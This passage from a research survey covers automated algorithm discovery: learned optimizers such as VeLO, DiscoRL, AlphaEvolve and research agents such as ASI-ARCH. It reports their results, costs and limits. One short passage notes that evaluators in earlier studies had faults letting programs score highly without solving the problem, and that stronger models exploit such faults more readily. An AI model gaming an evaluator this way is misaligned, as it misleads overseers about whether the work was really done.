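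Kelly and colleagues let each program contain up to six extra functions, each of which runs only if one stored number is smaller than another, so that a program can switch between ways of moving. Selection favoured programs that earned a high reward for steady walking and stayed upright for a long time. A further rule prevented programs that simply stood still from surviving. The best evolved program outperformed two kinds of carefully tuned neural network and used fewer parameters and operations. This is a good result for small, readable programs, but the evolved program is a controller for one robot and can't be used to train other models.

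Lion is the most useful descendant of AutoML-Zero. Chen and colleagues describe their search space as similar to AutoML-Zero's but meant for full-scale networks rather than the "toy tasks" used in AutoML-Zero. To work at that scale, they made the search much less open-ended.

### Learned optimizers

A neural network can represent update rules that nobody could write down as a formula. In 2016 Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an LSTM to output the step for each weight of another network. Such a learned optimizer replaces the fixed rule with

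w ← w − U(g, other signals; θ)

where g is the gradient and U is a small network with its own weights θ. The same U serves every weight, so it can train networks of any size.

Meta-learning sets θ. The outer loop trains many models with the current U, measures the losses they reach, and adjusts θ to make those losses lower. In principle, backpropagation could trace the final loss through every training step back to θ. In practice, a tiny change in θ early in training can send the whole run somewhere else, so the slopes are wildly unstable. Evolution strategies avoid this by nudging θ in a random direction ε and also in the opposite direction, then comparing the two results:

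slope ≈ ε · [L(θ + σε) − L(θ − σε)] / 2σ

Here σ is the size of the nudge. If the +ε run ends at a loss of 0.50 and the −ε run at 0.54, θ moves a little towards +ε. The outer loop repeats this with many other directions and models.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) took this approach furthest. For each weight matrix, an LSTM takes in summary information such as the average gradients, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. It generates the weights of a tiny network, with four units per layer, that calculates the step for each individual weight. The LSTM requires more computation than the tiny network, but it runs only once per matrix.

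The Google team trained VeLO on a wide variety of small tasks, including image networks, Transformers and other learned optimizers. Training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. By comparison, the 2017 architecture search that had seemed to use so much compute took 2,000 GPU-days.

On a set of 83 small test tasks, VeLO needed no tuning and beat Adam with a tuned learning rate every time. It was more than four times as fast on about half of the tasks. On more than 85% of them, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 runs of NAdamW, a relative of Adam, each with different settings. VeLO's steps grew at the start of training and shrank towards the end, as they do in human-designed schedules, although nobody had built a schedule into it.

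VeLO performed poorly on tasks beyond the range of its training. It did worse than ordinary optimizers on models with over about 500 million parameters and on runs of over about 200,000 steps. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned human-designed optimizer, even though each of VeLO's steps used four times as much data. When VeLO trained a simulated four-legged "ant" with one reinforcement learning method, the ant learned only to stand still.

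### VeLO tested again

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, compared VeLO with five standard optimizers on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark group: predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans, classifying ImageNet pictures and predicting properties of molecules. The scores below combine the times each optimizer took to reach set targets. An optimizer that was fastest on every task would score 1.

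| Optimizer | Reaching training targets | Reaching validation targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, planned for a 25% shorter run | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Two versions of plain gradient descent with momentum scored zero throughout. Rezk and colleagues concluded that VeLO did not train faster, even though its meta-learning had minimised training loss. They left the other optimizers untuned, which makes the result worse for VeLO.

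VeLO nevertheless had the best validation scores, which usually matter more to users. Rezk and colleagues suspect this was a side effect of VeLO fitting the training data less closely, because on several of the tasks a network that fits its training data too closely does worse on new data. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no settings. The user has to specify the number of training steps in advance, and this choice can determine whether training succeeds. VeLO reached the training target on the advertising task only when the step count was set for the shorter run, and on the molecule task only when it was set for the full run.

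Training a learned optimizer like VeLO takes a lot of compute, which is justified only if the optimizer then saves time on many new tasks. VeLO was least reliable on large models, where saving time would have been most valuable.

### Learning what to predict

A search can discover more in reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Most human-designed update rules also train a value function, which predicts future reward.

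The usual way to train a value function is temporal-difference learning. Suppose the agent expects 5 more points, earns 1, and then expects 6. If a point counts for 10% less with each step of delay, the better estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the rule raises the earlier prediction from 5 towards 6.4. Using one prediction as a target for another is called bootstrapping.

*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) searched for update rules written as formulas. The results followed the same pattern as AutoML-Zero's. The search rediscovered temporal-difference learning when it started from nothing, and when it started from a well-known human-designed rule, it found variants that resemble recent human corrections for overestimated values.

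*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) investigated whether a search could find alternatives to value functions and temporal-difference learning. Its method, Learned Policy Gradient, gives the agent a list of extra outputs without defining what they predict. A recurrent network processes a stretch of the agent's experience and sets targets for the policy and the extra outputs. The outer loop adjusts this network so that the agents it trains earn more reward.

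The extra outputs came to replace a value function, and the network learned its own form of bootstrapping. Although the team had developed the rule only on toy problems, it could also train agents to play Atari games at a respectable level. It did not beat the best human-designed rules, and two years later no learned rule with so little built-in structure had beaten them either.

### How DiscoRL works

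In 2025 a Google DeepMind team with several of the same members published a much larger version in *Nature*. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) call it DiscoRL. The search for a rule works as follows:

1. A large population of agents plays different games, one game per agent. Each agent outputs a policy and two lists of predictions without a defined meaning, one for the situation and one for each possible action.
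2. A shared neural network, the meta-network, reads the agent's outputs and rewards over a stretch of play and produces a target for each output.
3. Each agent adjusts its weights by gradient descent to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. After several such updates, the program estimates how well the agents now play. It calculates how a change in the meta-network would have improved their play, and adjusts the meta-network accordingly.

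In simplified form, the loss for each agent is

loss = D(target policy, policy) + D(target predictions, predictions) + auxiliary terms

where D measures the distance between two outputs. The auxiliary terms train a few predictions that people did define, including the value of each action.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are random at first and the agents learn nothing useful. The seventeenth number in an agent's list, for example, comes to forecast danger only if agents whose seventeenth number forecasts danger earn more reward, not because anyone chose that role for it.

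Unlike VeLO, which computes how far to move each weight for a loss that someone has already defined, DiscoRL's meta-network sets the targets the agent is trained toward. An ordinary optimizer then updates the weights.

### What DiscoRL achieved

The team discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, on the 57 standard Atari games, and then used it to train new agents. Scores on these games are normalised so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player:

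score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

If random play earns 2 points, a human earns 30 and the agent earns 100, the normalised score is 98 / 28 = 3.5. A few games allow very high scores, so researchers often report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57 reached 13.86, higher than any human-designed rule had scored.

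The Atari score alone is weak evidence of generality, because the search had optimised the rule on the same games. People had also spent a decade developing their own rules on those games, so the comparison is less unfair than it may seem. Tests on unseen environments are more informative. Disco57 performed well on ProcGen, a set of games with freshly generated levels, and on two harder games, Crafter and NetHack. These differ from Atari in what the agent sees and what it can do. The rule also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those in the search.

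The team then added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks, to the training games. The resulting rule, Disco103, outperformed Disco57 on games not used to train either rule, so more varied environments and more experience led to better rules. The search benefits from compute, but unlike with the Transformer, the published comparisons don't establish that the finished rule's advantage over human-designed ones widens as agents get larger.

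DiscoRL's search used fairly little compute for its results. *GREMLIN* (2026), a small-scale follow-up, notes that Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total. Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, or about 123,000 core-hours, compared with VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months (nearly three million TPU-hours). The chips differ, so the comparison is rough, but DiscoRL clearly used much less compute.

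### Did the search find a concept?

Oh and colleagues analysed what the undefined predictions had come to encode. Some identified upcoming events, such as large rewards, over moderate stretches of time. Others anticipated the future entropy of the agent's policy, which measures how undecided the agent is. Entropy is high when several actions are about equally likely and close to zero when one action is nearly certain. Predicting it gives the agent some warning of a difficult choice.

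The learned rule's predictions of large rewards and indecision are the strongest candidate so far for a machine-made concept. Nobody told the search to predict either, and the standard value function, which adds up all future reward, doesn't isolate either. The rule that uses these predictions also beat the human-designed rules, whereas AutoML-Zero's programs beat only simple baselines.

Researchers already had related ideas. In 2011, Sutton and colleagues proposed that agents should learn to predict many signals besides reward, using the same machinery as a value function. Human-designed rules have also long included entropy, usually as a bonus that keeps an agent exploring. The particular choice of predictions and the way the meta-network uses them seem to be new. Strictly, this could be called a modification of known parts or, more generously, an invention, since no human-designed rule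 contains the same mechanism.

People made the larger conceptual step. Reinforcement learning researchers had assumed that somebody must define what an agent predicts, and Oh, Hessel and colleagues dropped that assumption when they designed the Learned Policy Gradient. The search then determined what the agent would predict. DiscoRL also keeps most of the human framework: an agent that maximises reward, a policy, gradient descent, and a value function among the auxiliary terms. Even the outer loop evaluates the agents with a human-designed reinforcement learning method.

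The human-defined parts seem to matter. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compared the rule with a version that lacked its auxiliary parts, on a simple game of catching a falling object. On an 8 × 8 grid, both versions finished with nearly the same score. On a harder 16 × 16 grid, the reduced version finished 0.76 lower on a normalised scale. When the researchers moved the reward partway through training on the small grid, however, the reduced version adapted better at first.

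It is also hard to learn anything from DiscoRL's rule, because it is a file of network weights, whereas anyone can read Lion's three lines and build on them. The team could show what some of the predictions correlate with, but it did not reduce the rule to a principle that people could teach or adapt by hand. Real and colleagues had preferred programs to learned networks for this reason. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers had hardly compared the ways of finding such rules, which now include language models that propose code.

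### Who uses it

The team released its code and the weights of Disco103, so other researchers can train agents with the rule without repeating the search. The follow-ups from late 2026 mostly study the rule itself. *GREMLIN* reuses the discovery procedure but uses randomly generated neural networks as environments. It takes about 225 million steps, roughly 150 times fewer than Disco57 needed.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a standard human-designed method for teams of agents, on tasks where an agent's teammates are also learning. The two responded differently when their partners adapted. To check whether poor tuning explained this, the researchers ran 432 trials with different learning rates and entropy settings. Tuning hardly changed Disco103's results on two tasks but clearly improved MAPPO's on one of them. The difference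 therefore seems to come from the discovered rule.

Such work is an early sign of interest in the rule, which *Nature* published only a year ago. But the rule has not yet displaced human-designed ones in the training of language models, where reinforcement learning now matters most commercially. People designed both GRPO and GSPO, the methods that DeepSeek and Qwen have described for this training.

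## Language models that evolve code: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random and needed about a trillion tries. A language model trained on large amounts of code can propose changes that usually run and often make sense. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) keep the evolutionary loop of earlier searches but have a language model write the mutations.

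### The loop

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. To start, a person supplies a first program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The person also writes an evaluation function, which here checks that no circles overlap and returns the sum of the radii. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what the system then repeats:

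1. Pick a parent program from a database of scored programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores, some instructions and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or papers.
3. Ask a language model for an improvement. It usually returns a list of edits, each with a block of existing code and the code to put in its place.
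4. Apply the edits to the parent, which gives a child program.
5. Run the child and score it.
6. Put promising children back into the database with their scores.

If the first step always took the best program, the search could get stuck on one idea. The database therefore combines two older methods. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, and an island model lets several populations develop mostly apart. The fifth step can start with easy tests and move on to harder ones only if the child program does well.

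For many mathematical problems, the evolving program searches for a solution rather than directly encoding one. Each new program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far. The best early programs tended to be good at making large gains from poor solutions, and later ones at fine-tuning. Several different programs often contributed to the final solution.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

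FunSearch ran a simpler version of this loop on one short function. Its best-known result was a larger cap set, which is a set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. It found one with 512 points in eight dimensions, 16 more than the previous record. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files with hundreds of lines, in any language |
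| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many AI chips at once |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Choice of language model | Small; larger ones did not help | The strongest available; better ones help |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, instructions, background |
| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |

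The drop in the number of samples matters most because a search that needs only thousands of tests can use around 100 hours of computing on each. The tests can therefore be much closer to real use than AutoML-Zero's were.

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when they used only a small language model, took the background out of the prompt, let only one function evolve, or stopped the model from improving its own instructions. Removing evolution also worsened results, both on matrix multiplication and on a sphere-packing problem. The version without evolution gave the model the same starting program every time, so the comparison shows that building on earlier attempts helps, but it doesn't establish whether that requires an elaborate evolutionary method.

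### Forty-eight multiplications

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the grid and again to multiply the blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a scheme for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48.

The scheme also works on matrices divided into blocks, so the reduction grows with the size of the matrix. For matrices 4,096 numbers wide, which need six levels of blocks, the number of multiplications falls by 12%, from 49⁶ (about 13.8 billion) to 48⁶ (about 12.2 billion).

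Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years "in this setting", a qualification that matters because other methods need 48 or fewer multiplications under narrower conditions. *Matrix multiplication update*, a post on the mathematics blog cp4space, mentions a little-known method by Shmuel Winograd that also takes 48. It requires a × b to equal b × a, which holds for numbers but not for matrices, so it fails when the entries are blocks. DeepMind's earlier AlphaTensor had reached 47, but only for arithmetic limited to the numbers 0 and 1. Also in 2025, the mathematicians Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication scheme that, unlike AlphaEvolve's, needs no complex numbers.

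For very large matrices, better methods than this scheme had been known for decades. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calculates that applying the scheme repeatedly takes about n^2.792 operations for matrices of width n, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's algorithm. Other mathematicians had reached n^2.780 by 1979 with more indirect methods.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication scheme by evolving a program that searches for such schemes by gradient descent. It started from a standard program that used the Adam optimizer. Over 15 mutations, the language model replaced Adam with AdamW, added random noise in several places, limited large values in repeating cycles, and introduced a penalty that pulls every number towards a whole or half number. Most of these changes are familiar in machine learning, so by the standard used for human work, the program counts as a combination of existing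 techniques, although the scheme it found was new.

The same approach improved the best known result for 14 of 54 matrix sizes and matched it for 38. AlphaEvolve was also tried on more than 50 other open problems, where it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The gains varied greatly. One bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924, while the side of a hexagon packed with smaller hexagons shrank from 4.000 to 3.942.

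### The matrix multiplication exponent

The exponent ω is the smallest power for which multiplying two matrices of width n takes roughly n^ω operations. For about 40 years, every improvement in the known upper bound on ω relied on the "laser method". In its recent forms, this method turns the search for a better bound into a numerical optimisation problem. Any valid setting of the parameters proves an upper bound, and better settings prove smaller ones. This suits automated search because each candidate gets an exact score.

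In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the upper bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in August 2026. They first rewrote the problem to run on AI chips, which let them handle nearly 7 million parameters, compared with about 25,000 in earlier work. Gradient descent with Adam then lowered the bound by 0.000097. After that, they used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the optimisation program. Each trial took about five hours on one GPU and began from the best solution its parent program had found. This brought the total reduction to 0.000162, about 40% of which came from the AlphaEvolve stage.

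Dupont and colleagues note that their gain is similar in size to most gains since 1990, and that larger ones would probably need new mathematical ideas. Less than two months later, Zadeh (2026) broke their record in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, using a different optimiser on the same kind of problem to reach 2.37115924.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a machine-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, an improvement about 750 times as large as the one in August. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) says the proof contains new ideas and extends it to every number system of the relevant kind.

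Li (2026) explains in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* where the gain came from. In the 1980s Strassen studied a calculation that takes little computation and contains two pieces. These cannot be joined directly into one larger matrix multiplication, because an index that labels rows in one piece labels columns in the other. The laser method works around this problem with some loss, and later work mostly reduced that loss. OpenAI's proof shows that the pieces can be joined if one takes many copies of the calculation. Applying this once to Strassen's original example lowers the bound on the exponent from 2.479 to 2.322, which is better than anything the laser method had achieved.

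Li also cites a 2015 proof that a broad version of the laser method, applied to the standard starting object, cannot get below 2.3078. In the August work, AlphaEvolve's evaluator accepted only solutions to one laser-method problem, so no series of edits could have reached 2.25, just as NASNet's controller could not have found attention.

The limit came from the problem people had set, since another AI system did change the method. Accounts differ on how new its idea was. Li calls it a new technique at the heart of the proof. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's October results, rates the argument as new for a bound of this kind but traces its ingredients to known methods. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes OpenAI's follow-up preprint of 24 November, which puts the exponent at exactly 9/4 with a proof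 that a computer has only partly checked. If the proof holds, no future algorithm can have a lower exponent.

### Faster kernels and fuller machines

AlphaEvolve's most useful early results were inside Google. One was a faster kernel for training Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one demanding operation on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip and compiler. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing tile sizes, measuring speed on real chips, and the team held back half of the matrix shapes for a final test. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

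The second figure is so much smaller because the kernel is only one part of training. If a part takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the saving is

saving = f · (1 − 1/s)

A kernel that is 1.23 times as fast takes 81% of its old time, a saving of 19%. If that saving is 1% of the total training time, the kernel originally took about 5% of the total. Even an infinitely fast version could therefore save only about 5%. To save more, AlphaEvolve would have to speed up other parts of training, and the savings from each would also be limited.

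The second result concerns Google's data centres, where a scheduler assigns jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of processor capacity can't accept more jobs even if most of its memory is free, and that memory goes to waste. Starting from the rule then in use, AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula to rank the available machines:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the same for memory. If a job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on one machine, that machine scores −3. If it would take half of the free processor capacity but only a tenth of the free memory on another, that machine scores −5.8. The scheduler picks the first machine, which scores higher because the job would take equal shares of both resources. According to Novikov and colleagues, the formula recovers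 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. They preferred it to a policy trained with deep reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read it and predict what it will do.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of attention that Google uses to run a Transformer on GPUs. It edited code that a compiler had already optimised, making the attention kernel 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster. Human experts confirmed that the edited code was correct for every possible input.

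The faster kernels compute the same function as before, so the network behaves as it did and needs less computing time. A 1% cut in training time is a compute multiplier of about 1.01, and nothing suggests that it grows with scale. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the first year of use published in May, contains many more results of this kind:

- AlphaEvolve became a regular tool in the design of Google's next AI chips, and one of its circuits went into the silicon.
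- It found better rules for what to keep in a cache in two days, where earlier efforts had taken months.
- It cut the extra data that the Spanner database writes to storage by 20%.
- The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers, with better quality.
- In a network that plans the flow of electricity, it raised the share of workable solutions from 14% to over 88%.

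Google DeepMind selected these successes itself. It does not report how many attempts failed or how well people had already tuned the systems that AlphaEvolve improved, so a doubling of speed may partly reflect a slow starting point. It also mentions progress on neural network building blocks but gives no example.

### Does evolution add anything to the model?

AlphaEvolve is not open to inspection, so outside researchers have built their own versions, such as OpenEvolve. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is designed to need fewer attempts. It discards candidates that resemble earlier ones and learns which of several language models to use. One published circle-packing run needed only 150 generations and cost about $12.

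In AlphaEvolve, the scores affect only the contents of the prompt. According to *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), TTT-Discover also trains the language model during the search, on the problem it is trying to solve. When choosing parent programs, it favours those with good descendants and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

Such systems have many parts, and the strong results could come mainly from the language model. Critics of architecture search had raised the same doubt in 2019 and settled much of it with random search. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, used two equivalents. In independent sampling, the model writes many programs from the same prompt and the researchers keep the best. In sequential sampling, the prompt also contains a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever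 their scores. They gave ShinkaEvolve and both baselines $20 for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Higher is better in all five of these:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
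| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Across the nine problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling ignores scores when it picks programs for the prompt, so selecting programs by score does not seem to explain much of ShinkaEvolve's success. But Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and $20 is a small budget. AlphaEvolve, which probably had more money and more expert hints, did much better on the kissing number (how many equal spheres can touch a central one), so the methods' results may differ more on harder problems.

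How people stated the problem made a larger difference. On one inequality, every method lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search could cover a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Rewriting the problem lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the search had. Hints in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice on packing circles, but in only one of three with a plain prompt.

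*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared the parts of these systems on a much larger scale. It tested 30 search methods with four language models on three mathematical problems, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. The baseline method writes several variants of the best program so far, keeps the best one and repeats. No method was reliably best across models and problems. Small additions to the baseline, such as sometimes choosing the program to modify at random, improved the overall results, but versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler methods. The models were fairly small, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. Because the baseline also improves programs step by step, the study tests the value of complicated ways of choosing which program to modify, not the value of step-by-step improvement itself.

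Many published rankings are unreliable because they rest on very few runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compared three evolutionary systems on the Heilbronn problem, in which points must be placed so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. AdaEvolve came first when each system had one run, but EvoX did when each kept the best of forty. Going from one run to forty raised expected scores by 15% to 19%, while the systems differed from one another by no more than about 4%. Gupta and colleagues started several methods, stopped the weak ones early and gave their compute to the rest, much as Li and Talwalkar had done with random architectures. This worked better than committing to one method picked at random.

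Some evidence does favour iterative search. In *AutoAssumption* (2026), OpenEvolve scored 79.7 on a task about compressing the data a language model stores while it reads, and AIDE, another program search, scored 78.5. The model used in both searches scored only 71.4 when it wrote programs from scratch. However, both searches also started from a good human-designed method, which could account for part of the gap. Together with the AlphaEvolve tests, these results suggest that showing a model earlier programs helps a lot, but that sophisticated selection among them adds little consistent benefit.

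Farahbakhsh and colleagues take this further and let a coding agent run the search. The agent decides which past attempts to look up, runs its own experiments and chooses when to submit candidates. On tasks in kernel engineering, biology, algorithm design and mathematics, it beat the earlier systems, usually at lower cost. On 11 standard tasks, it matched or beat every rival that used the same language model. The agent still depends on a database of past attempts and an automatic evaluator, but it no longer relies on a selection rule that people fixed in advance.

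The work also showed that several evaluators from earlier studies had faults that let programs earn high scores without properly solving the problem. A stronger model is better at finding such faults, so the evaluator needs to improve along with it.

### Novelty and reach

The result closest to a new AI algorithm is an improved form of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move in a game by simulating many possible continuations. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) developed it with AlphaEvolve in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They fixed the overall procedure and let the language model rewrite five functions inside it, such as the rule for choosing which branch to explore and the rule for passing results back up the tree. The most consistent of several evolved versions ranked first in all four groups of tests against 15 established versions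 of tree search. The tests covered more than 400 environments, including games not used during the evolution. Some of the evolved formulas are unfamiliar, but they replace human-written formulas that served the same roles.

| Find | Novelty | What it built on | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-multiplication scheme | New scheme of a known type, from a composed program | Strassen's method, gradient descent | Mathematics; a version without complex numbers followed |
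| Exponent of 2.371177 | Tuned | Laser method | A record for less than two months |
| Tile-size rule | Tuned | Expert-designed rule | Gemini's training |
| Scheduling formula | Modified | Google's earlier rule | All of Google's data centres |
| Attention kernel | Tuned | FlashAttention, a human design | A widely used model at Google |
| Game-playing search | Modified | Monte Carlo tree search | Research so far |

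None of these changes affects how a neural network learns, and in most cases the evaluator could not have rewarded a change that did. The tile-size search measured only the speed of a multiplication, and the scheduling search measured only how well machines were used. But an evaluation function can also train a network and return its accuracy. Novikov and colleagues give the example of an image classifier, for which the language model suggests adding more residual blocks and switching from Adam to AdamW. Research agents have since used similar loops to search for better architectures and training recipes.

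## Research agents that design architectures and training recipes

In a system like AlphaEvolve, the language model receives earlier programs and their scores and returns an edit. A research agent takes on more of a researcher's job by reading papers, forming hypotheses, planning and running experiments, interpreting the results and keeping notes. Since 2024, several groups have used such agents to design architectures or improve training recipes (the optimizer, its settings and the other choices behind a training run).

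### How an agent runs an experiment

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent work as the only researcher on an image network for ten weeks. For each experiment, the agent did the following:

1. Read the log of all earlier experiments and, if useful, search the literature.
2. Write down a hypothesis that changes one thing, with a reason and either a published source or a note that there is none.
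3. Edit the code and check that the new design stays within the limits on size and compute.
4. Submit the training job and stop until it ends.
5. Read the training log and record the result with a short interpretation.
6. Keep the change if it beats the best design so far, and otherwise undo it.

The notes and logs contain more information than the single score that guides an evolutionary search. An agent can read that a run became unstable halfway through, or that two designs with different results differ in only one gate, and use that to plan the next experiment.

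One direct comparison suggests that this helps. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared their research agent, ASI-ARCH, with the code-evolution system OpenEvolve, giving each the same language model and 120 attempts at improving an architecture. ASI-ARCH produced a usable design in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. ASI-ARCH's best training loss was 6.4% below the baseline, and OpenEvolve's was 0.9% below. But ASI-ARCH had about 45 usable designs and OpenEvolve had ten, so some of the advantage probably comes from writing code that runs more often, not from better hypotheses. Xu and colleagues had also built ASI-ARCH for this task, while OpenEvolve is a general tool.

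### From idea to finished paper

In 2024, Sakana AI and academic partners released The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research from idea to finished paper. People supplied a topic and a small working program, such as one that trains a tiny language model. The system proposed ideas, checked them against the literature, edited and ran the program, plotted the results, wrote the paper and reviewed it. Each paper cost about $15 to produce. A second version, released in 2025, no longer needed the starting program.

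Sakana submitted three papers from the second version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers scored one of them 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. The paper tested whether a penalty would help networks combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that it didn't.

This was an early sign that an agent could complete a small study, but the bar was low. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, this workshop specifically invited negative results, and people had picked the three papers from a larger batch. Sakana itself judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

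Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, criticize systems like the AI Scientist for pursuing open-ended research with unclear goals, which makes their discoveries hard to verify. Architecture design avoids much of this problem because researchers can check whether a new design runs and compare it with an established one by training both.

### ASI-ARCH and linear attention

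ASI-ARCH looked for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each word with all the others, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it once per word, so the work only doubles. The human-designed DeltaNet, which served as the starting point and main baseline, updates its memory matrix S with the rule

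S ← S + β · (v − S·k) · kᵀ

Here k and v are the new word's key and value. S·k is what the memory currently returns for that key, and β sets how far the update moves that result towards v. If the memory returns 2, v is 5, β is 0.5 and the key has length 1, the memory returns 3.5 for that key after the update.

Xu and colleagues distilled about 100 papers on linear attention into some 150 notes. In each round, one part of the system takes a parent from the ten best designs so far. It reads four other good designs and the notes that best match the weaknesses of earlier designs, then writes a new design with a stated motivation. A second part trains the new design and fixes errors in its code. A third part compares the result with those of similar designs and records what the experiment suggests.

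The system ranks designs by a combined score:

fitness = ⅓ · [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's score]

The judge is a language model that rates a design's novelty, complexity and efficiency from 1 to 10. Xu and colleagues set DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed variant, at 10, so no design can score higher than an existing modification of DeltaNet. They also discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a result usually means that the network has access to the words it is supposed to predict. This is sensible, but it would also discard a real improvement of that size.

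The tests took place at three scales and used about 20,000 GPU-hours in total:

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 | 105 counted as state of the art |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | See below |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. This is little evidence of progress, because the count would grow linearly even if the search learned nothing, as long as every attempt had the same chance of passing a fixed threshold. The threshold was also low in the first stage, where three-quarters of the designs passed it.

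### How large the gains were

These are the average accuracies in the final test. Eight of the benchmarks had guided the search and six were new.

| Design | Eight search benchmarks | Six new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76% | 44.74% | 51.04% |
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 55.09% | 44.28% | 50.46% |
| Mamba2 (human) | 56.47% | 44.61% | 51.38% |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28% | 44.99% | 52.01% |
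| HierGateNet | 56.59% | 45.40% | 51.79% |
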